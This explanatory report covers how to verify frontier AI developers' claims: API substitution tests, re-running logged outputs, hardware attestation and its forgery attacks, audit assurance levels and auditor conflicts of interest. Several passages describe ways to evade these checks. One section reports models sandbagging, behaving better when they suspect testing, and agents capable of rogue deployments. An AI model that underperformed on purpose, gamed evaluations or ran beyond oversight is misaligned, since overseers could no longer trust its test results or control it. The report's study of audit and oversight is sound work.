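An auditor without access to a developer's servers can still study the answers the servers return. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* treats this as a statistical test in which the auditor uses a sample of answers to decide whether they come from the promised model or a different one. The auditor should rarely accuse an honest provider or miss a substitution. This is hard because the same model gives varying answers to the same question, and honest providers choose different settings, which also change the answers.

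The method in *API-TAIL* is meant to allow for those settings. The auditor sends the service 200 questions, which costs less than 16 cents, and uses a separate copy of the promised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. A change of settings tends to affect all the answers. For example, a higher "temperature" makes word choice more random, so the whole batch becomes more surprising. The method estimates and corrects for this shift, then counts the answers that still look out of place. Too many such answers suggest that some came from another model.

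In tests on 26 honest services, the method's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The experimenters also built batches in which another model had written about one answer in ten. The method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute model and setting they tried.

An older method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks each API answer among many that the auditor's own copy of the model gives to the same question. It did well in its original tests but detected none of the main substitutions in the *API-TAIL* experiments, where it had to tolerate the same range of settings an honest provider might use.

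*API-TAIL*'s method also failed seriously with one substitute, the previous release of the promised model, served by the model's own developer. Under the settings a typical customer would use, the method never detected the substitution when this release produced a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when the share was a quarter.

That failure matters for AI agreements because a developer that wanted to break a promise would probably find it easier to serve a slightly altered version of the audited model, perhaps one retrained to refuse fewer requests, than to switch to an unrelated model. The experiments covered models that a provider might use to save money, so they give little reason to expect the method to catch such an alteration.

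The auditor also needs the promised model's weights. These are public for open models, but the developer of a closed model would have to let the auditor use a copy under supervision. The auditor should send its questions from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. Otherwise, Birch could recognise the auditor and send it answers from the approved model.

### Re-running a random sample

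An auditor can check individual answers much more precisely if the developer logs them. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one using random numbers. A computer generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If Birch logs each prompt, answer and seed, an auditor with a trusted copy of the model can work out what the model should have written.

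Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach on three open models. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched. When the provider had secretly used a 4-bit copy, the method detected it almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. A subtler kind of compression typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Re-running an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the auditor's computer can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of one after another.

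A variant of the method compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit copy after only two tokens, but it can't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by other means, pass it through the correct model and record valid fingerprints.

The auditor can re-run a random sample of the logged outputs instead of all of them. If a share *f* of the outputs is false and the auditor re-runs *n*, the chance of finding at least one false output is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 0.1% are false, re-running 3,000 finds at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* re-runs, so finding falsification at a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000. The number of re-runs needed hardly depends on the size of the log, so 3,000 are enough for a rate of 0.1% whether the log holds a million outputs or a billion.

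This calculation assumes that a re-run detects every false output it checks. If it detected only half of them, the auditor would need 6,000 re-runs for the same confidence. The developer must also hand over hashes of its log before it learns which entries the auditor will choose. Otherwise, it could correct only those entries.

Random checks are unlikely to catch rare breaches, even serious ones. If Birch falsified ten outputs out of ten million, 3,000 re-runs would have a 0.3% chance of finding one. A single answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more harm than thousands of answers from a cheaper model, so the auditor may also want to check the entries that look most dangerous.

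### Checking changes to the weights

Re-running can also help when a developer trains an audited model further. Such fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, even if the developer did only what it had declared. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check whether the new weights came from the old ones through the agreed training.

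AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes. Afterwards, the customer chooses some blocks for a TEE to recompute. The TEE needs to hold only one block at a time, so it can check a model too large to fit inside it. The customer gets the result of the check but never sees the weights.

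Keeping these records slowed the fine-tuning of two language models by 11% to 36%, depending on block size. If a provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, re-running ten at random would catch it about 65% of the time, and re-running just under 30 would raise this to 95%. A provider that understood the system would tamper with as few blocks as possible. If altering one block were enough, re-running ten would catch it only 1% of the time.

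Storage is another obstacle. For a model with 14 billion weights, AFTUNE saved at least 179 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, fine-tuning on two million examples would produce about 175 terabytes, unless the provider saved less and recalculated more later. This may be acceptable for modest fine-tuning, but the original training of a frontier model would require much more storage.

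### Why identical runs can differ

Two runs of the same model can give different results even if nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can therefore change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If it first added 0.4 and 0.4, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which it would round to 101.

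AI chips keep more digits, but they do billions of additions, and the order of those additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling at the time. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model received the same question 1,000 times, with the software set to pick the most likely word every time, and produced 80 different answers.

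Auditors who re-run a model's outputs have to tolerate small mismatches, which a dishonest developer could exploit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* estimates that about 0.1 bit per token stays unchecked when an auditor re-runs outputs with the same seed. In a 500-token answer, that is 50 bits, enough to hide about six letters. This is probably far too little to disguise the output of a substantially different model, but across billions of answers it could carry a lot of secret information out of a data centre.

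Other systems can leave more room for cheating. Jin and colleagues found that when AFTUNE checked a model's answers in bfloat16, a number format with few digits that is common in AI, ordinary rounding errors were large enough for an attacker to hide changes among them. A more precise format made the errors thousands of times smaller but requires more computing resources.

One response is to agree on a limit for numerical deviation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a provider first commit to a full-precision version of its model, then prove cryptographically how far the numbers in a given run strayed from it. An auditor could check that the deviation was within the limit. The parties would still have to choose the limit, and a loose one would again leave room to cheat.

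More recent work tries to remove the need for any tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the differences between runs are mostly predictable. Runs matched to the last bit when they used the same chip model, software, compression format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests handled together). The exceptions came from certain routines, used for some compressed models, that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of the conditions the developer has to record, only the batch size changes while the service runs, and logging it takes one extra number per pass through the model.

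Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduces the results of several Nvidia GPUs, including their rounding errors. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) did the same for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's computation. An auditor could use such programs to check a run without owning the same chips as the developer.

With exact re-running, a mismatch would no longer have an innocent explanation, provided that the log recorded the conditions correctly. The rounding errors would also become evidence, because if Birch secretly processed extra requests together with the logged ones, the batch size would change, and the rounding would often change with it. But Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and that batch size stopped affecting how a model read its prompts once they were longer than about 4,000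 tokens. Cankaya also tested the program mainly on a model with four billion weights, so it has not yet been shown to work on frontier models.

### What the inspector still has to trust

Attestation requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, because every signature depends on its keys. A dishonest manufacturer could sign a false attestation for a machine that runs different software. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can later choose which signature to trust. But the developer then has to load its weights into all of them, and a flaw in any one could expose the weights.

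Even an honest manufacturer can make mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let a dishonest cloud operator forge attestations from AMD processors using software alone. AMD has issued updates, but inspectors have to track such flaws and refuse attestations from machines that haven't installed the fixes.

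Physical access is a bigger problem. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed that someone who controlled a server's software and could briefly open the machine could forge attestations on Intel's current system. The equipment cost less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and no simple software update can fix the weakness. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand attackers with physical access.

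That is a reasonable limit for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider and trusts the provider to guard them. Under an AI agreement, however, the party being checked often owns the building that houses the servers. Research systems often make the same assumption as the manufacturers. PAL*M (2026), which attests to properties of large AI models, assumes the GPU hardware is trustworthy and does not cover physical attacks. In practice, attestation needs locks, seals or cameras that the inspector has reason to trust. Without them, its signatures are weak evidence of what software is running if the owner is determined to cheat.

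Attestation shows what software a machine is running, but not that the customer is connected to that machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could present the attestation of a genuine machine and quietly send the customer's data to another. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The last step of Attestable Audits, in which a customer confirms the model, would need protection against this attack.

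Re-running depends less on the developer's chips, but the auditor needs a trusted computer to do it on. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can guard. They also want tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. In 2025 they thought a cheat could probably get around both on-chip checks and re-running until researchers made substantial progress. The work on exact re-running is such progress, but the attacks of 2026 show that on-chip security still needs much more work.

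Finally, a random sample can contain only what is in the log. If Birch logged every answer from its approved model and none from a second model, all 3,000 re-runs would match. Inspectors would need evidence from outside the log to find the second model.

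## How a third-party audit is done and how much assurance it gives

Birch's second model might show up in a bill for extra servers, or an engineer who worked on it might mention it in an interview. Third-party auditors look for this kind of evidence as well as testing the company's software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how they could do this. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits.

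### Evaluations, compliance reviews and audits

An evaluation of Birch's model measures how many of the 200 weapons questions it can answer, but not whether Birch ran the test before every release. Checking that requires a compliance review, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

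Homewood and colleagues avoid the word "audit" for this work because audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance, and they often check legal duties. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as covering the company's own policies, the law and good industry practice, and including evaluations where they help. Companies and journalists use these words loosely, so reading what an assessor did is safer than relying on the label.

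A reviewer can assess the framework as written or break it down into controls that are either in place or not. For example, "We test models thoroughly before release" could become two controls: a named manager approves each release, and a log shows a completed test with the right model's hash. Controls are easier to check, but whoever writes them decides what "thoroughly" means. A reviewer can also rate how well developed each company process is, which captures more than a yes or no but leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

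### Scope, criteria and access

An audit begins with a contract that sets out which systems and risks the auditor will examine, which standard the auditor will apply, and who will see the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. They recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, as many scientists do, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the outcome.

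The auditor then needs access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the calculations inside the model, and grey-box access is anything in between. An auditor also needs a version of the model without safeguards to find out how much harm it could do if they failed. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users.

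Auditors need access to documents and people. Homewood and colleagues list four kinds of source: published policies and organisation charts, internal reports, interviews with staff, and technical systems such as code and monitoring tools. An organisation chart may show who approves releases, but an auditor needs the release records and staff interviews to find out whether that person has ever refused one.

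Companies have reason to be careful about what they share with auditors. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can make auditors read documents in a guarded room, track which files they open, or divide the most sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets.

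### Testing a secret model with secret questions

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried out a confidential test in a trusted execution environment with Anthropic and the UK institute that publishes Inspect. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's test, so no real secrets were at stake.

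Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each organisation put its file on its own server, along with a made-up copy in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using the made-up copies, and submitted it with rules for how it could use the real files.
3. Both organisations read the program and the rules, and signed the code.
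4. The real files travelled in encrypted form to a protected Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. It ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went to moving the files, running the program and returning the result. People would probably need much longer to agree on a test of a real frontier model. The researcher could also see how the model was designed, which a developer would usually want to keep secret.

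In August 2026, Google DeepMind took part in a double-blind evaluation involving real secrets. AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. They could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot had not achieved this mutual secrecy, because neither side had put anything confidential at risk.

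The method still has to be shown to work on larger models, since Flash-Lite was a small model from the previous year. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the test also ran on Google's own cloud service, so the company under test controlled the building where the machines were kept. That is probably acceptable if the aim is to keep test questions out of training data, but it would not satisfy a rival government that suspected Google of opening the machines.

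### Gathering the evidence

Auditors compare a company's documents, its staff's accounts and its system logs. A release checklist might show that Birch finished a test on 3 May, while the log shows that the test stopped halfway. An engineer might then explain that the deadline had moved. Auditors can also repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to check whether it reported only the good results. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

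Interviews can reveal problems that nobody wrote down. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they hadn't reported to senior managers, but also warn that staff may censor themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, auditors will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

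### From the draft to the published report

Before finalising the conclusions, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company can correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditor missed, but it should not be able to negotiate the verdict. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording each objection and the auditor's response, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration.

The auditor should report what they examined and left out, the level of assurance, their conclusions and reasoning, and what the company should fix. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full report. The public may get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Homewood and colleagues also list a much weaker option, in which the company announces only that a review took place. Outsiders learn almost nothing from this, because a company could make the same announcement after a review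 that found ten breaches.

Publishing the findings does not make the company act on them, so the parties can agree in advance that a company will delay a release until it complies in the most important areas. Without such a rule, Birch could receive a report that it missed a test and release the model the next day.

### When a conclusion expires

If Birch gives its model access to the web a month after the audit, the report no longer accurately describes the system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. The conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance if one of these changed significantly.

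An auditor might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and carry out an extra review after a major training run, a release or an incident. But settings can change within hours, so only automated monitoring can keep up with them. Auditors have not yet agreed how large a change must be to require another review.

The time it takes to prepare a report can matter. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

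### Correct findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Developers have many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who tests Birch's best-known chatbot and finds it safe has learnt little about an unreleased agent that can change the company's own code.

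Even if the auditor picks the right model, the company may later change what surrounds it, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. Birch could relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some customers' questions to a different model without changing the weights or their hash. An auditor may also examine a test version whose settings never matched those that customers get.

Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model might refuse to plan a burglary but answer five innocent-looking questions, asked in separate conversations, whose answers together give the burglar a plan. Conversely, a model with dangerous skills may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls. Strong security in one place can also be misleading. A company might protect its public service well but store the model's weights on a poorly guarded server, and a thief who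 took them could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had approved.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Such an audit requires more time and access than testing a model, and auditors still have to say which parts they did not examine.

### What tests of behaviour can miss

Testers can underestimate a model by not trying hard enough. Suppose Birch's model has an 8% chance of answering each of the 200 weapons questions correctly on any one attempt. With one attempt per question, it would answer about 16 correctly and pass, because the limit is 20. With ten attempts per question, and assuming the attempts are independent, it would answer about 113 questions correctly at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%). The higher figure is the better guide to what a patient attacker could get, provided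 the attacker can recognise a correct answer. Better instructions, extra tools or some additional training can also bring out skills that a simple test misses.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, some models did worse on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead their developer to remove some of their abilities. Auditors can study a suspect model's internal calculations for signs of sandbagging, or train it briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. A jump is good evidence of hidden ability. If the score stays the same, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out.

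AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in ordinary use. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported the same year that training made models much less likely to break rules secretly, but also more likely to remark that they were being tested. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

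By early 2026, this had begun to affect what outside evaluators were willing to conclude. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after preliminary tests because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. According to an automated summary on PulseAugur, the same concern was one of the points on which the nonprofit evaluator METR disagreed with Anthropic's own assessment of the model. A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding bad intentions.

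Auditors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work. They can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, although this may leave out what influenced the answer. Monitoring a model in actual use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it finds problems only after they occur. To keep models from learning the tests, auditors can forbid the company to train on them. They can also plant unusual strings of text in the questions, because a later model that can complete those strings has probably seen the test.

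Even with these remedies, tests are still a very limited guide to how AI behaves in real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford University said that results vary for more reasons as testers move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of agents. An audit of a company that relies on such agents therefore needs evidence of how the company supervises them, as well as the agents' test scores.

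### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. At the two lower levels, auditors look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, while at the two higher levels they also look for deliberate deception. The levels do not measure how safe a company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

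| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems, internal records and staff | White-box access to all models, and to any relevant record or person | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice |
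| Methods | Private tests, limited attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, a few interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests, wider interviews, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automated monitoring, compute accounting, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Carelessness, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment, and major undeclared training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
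| Can miss | Skills that are hard to bring out, other systems, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast readiness, as of January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

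The costs are rough estimates, and both later dates depended on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The White House Accord does not specify a level, so a signatory could hire an auditor for a few weeks' work on one model and say it had kept its promise.

### One claim at each level

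Suppose Birch claims that it released no model last year without the agreed test. It lists 40 releases, but it skipped the test for one of them. It also left a preview for 500 business customers off the list because it does not count that as a release.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one model, reads the release policy and accepts Birch's written statement about the rest. The auditor could confirm that this model went through the test, but would probably not notice that another model had not. A careful report would limit its conclusion to the one model.

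An AAL-2 auditor might pick ten of the 40 releases at random and check their logs, hashes and approvals. The release without a test has a one-in-four chance of being in the sample. An auditor who checked all 40 would find it, unless Birch had forged the records. Even then, the auditor might miss the preview unless an employee mentioned it or the files included a customer's contract.

At AAL-3, the auditor watches releases as they happen and compares them with Birch's records of computing use. Serving the preview to 500 customers would take computing power that the declared models don't account for, so the auditor would probably discover it. This assumes that the monitoring tools work and that Birch hasn't tampered with them.

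At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that Birch may have done that. Separate teams check the tools and take some of the chips apart to look for tampering, and Birch's staff can earn a reward for reporting hidden computers. The auditor could then support Birch's claim well enough for a treaty, though not with complete certainty. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which is easy to do and hard to detect.

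### External assessments in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR saw drafts with and without the passages Anthropic wanted to keep secret, and judged that, on balance, Anthropic had good reasons for removing them. Both organisations revised their documents during the process. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. However, METR was checking Anthropic's argument rather than building its own case, so what Anthropic had chosen to discuss partly directed METR's attention.

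METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the March version generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. METR then examined Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating AI research, and published an updated review in May after Anthropic had agreed to changes. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also drew on evidence from its previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

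Another METR assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the unedited reasoning those models wrote before answering, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally.

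METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially in the following months. That July, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, which shows that the risk METR studied was real, though it doesn't prove the forecast right.

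The four companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether another company joined and then left.

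### Which forecasts have come true

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports confirm the claim that AAL-1 was already possible. The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of 2026 was partly right. In the four-company assessment, METR looked beyond individual models and used much internal information, both features of AAL-2. But the assessment window was one month, while AAL-2 requires several, and METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR ran a second exercise from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so these assessments are at least becoming regular.

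A full AAL-3 audit in early 2027 looks unlikely. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which is a step towards the constant access that AAL-3 requires. But in October, CNBC reported that nobody had settled how much access the evaluators would get or whom they would report to. An audit by evaluators who work on site but have no right to see the release records would still be closer to AAL-1.

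AAL-4 is further away, because it relies on hardware that can prove what it is running even when its owner wants to cheat. The test on Google's cloud showed that two organisations can keep real secrets from each other during an evaluation. But the attacks of 2026 showed that anyone who can open a server may still be able to forge its attestations. Engineers would have to solve that problem before late 2027 for the forecast to come true.

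## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

An auditor with full access to Birch's records must also be willing to report what it finds. Suppose Birch asks two firms to bid to audit it. One criticised three of its last ten clients, and the other criticised none. If Birch chooses and pays the auditor, it has an obvious reason to pick the second firm, and the first has a reason to criticise its clients less before it bids again.

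### How the company's money affects the audit

Besides looking for a lenient auditor, a company can narrow the scope of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an audit firm that agrees to test a few safety controls, which it may have helped design, and reports favorably on them. The report may be accurate, but customers could mistake it for approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

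Companies can also soften findings before publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports from firms it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. That could remove a lot, since a detail of how a company trains its model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

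Auditors may also hope to work one day for the company they audit. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics or philosophy, according to Celia Ford's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Transformer, 2026). Auditors who used to work for AI companies can also have a conflict of interest, because former employees often hold shares that they cannot sell for some time (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025).

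Penalties for a bad audit are often too small to outweigh these incentives. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from Birch and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest report would be harsh enough to end the contract, the auditor would lose $5 million by writing it. A soft report with a one-in-five chance of bringing a $745,000 fine would cost the auditor $149,000 on average. It may also damage the auditor's reputation, but a company that wants a lenient auditor might not mind.

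### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen.

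Andersen's partners knew Enron's accounts were risky. In February 2001 they met to discuss whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's experts on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

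That November, Enron admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by about $586 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as investigators began examining the company, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen's clients had already left.

The market did punish Andersen, but only after Enron's employees and investors had lost their jobs and savings. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying another big accounting firm, because so few are left. They might be even more reluctant to close one of the few organisations that can audit frontier AI.

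Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and puts independent directors in charge of choosing the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
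| Disclosing fees and ties | What readers know about the auditor | The company still chooses and pays |
| Cooling-off periods | How soon staff can change sides | The hope of a job later on |
| Assignment by a third party | Who chooses the auditor | The company's control over access |
| Pooled or public funding | Where the money comes from | The company may still choose |
| Insurers as clients | Who loses money if the audit is too lenient | Harm that no policy covers |
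| Accreditation | Who may do the work | Accredited firms still compete for clients |
| Public inspection of auditors | The chance that someone checks the audit | Political pressure on the inspectors |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. But disclosure can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't fully correct for the exaggeration. Auditors have professional rules that these advisers lacked, but the result is a reason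 not to rely on disclosure alone.

Accountants also treat heavy dependence on one client as a threat to independence, often when that client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A similar threshold would be hard to apply in AI, because a firm that audited only the six signatories of the White House Accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. Long cooling-off periods would also be difficult to impose, because they would exclude many of the few people who know how frontier models work. A compromise is to let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

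The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial there with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For about half of the plants, the trial assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution.

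The trial introduced these changes together and later added bonuses for accuracy, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. It's also much easier to repeat a smoke measurement than a judgement about a company's safety culture. Even so, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors. The PCAOB already gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies, based on their size.

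Insurers have a financial reason to want honest audits, since they pay for some accidents. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. Miles Brundage of AVERI expects insurers to ask for AI audits before they write certain policies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance, and employees of leading AI companies. But insurance does little about the worst outcomes, because an insurer that owes at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

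California is trying accreditation through laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. They set standards for "independent verification organizations" and create a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A group of experts was due to advise in November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced companies and how to define an adequate audit.

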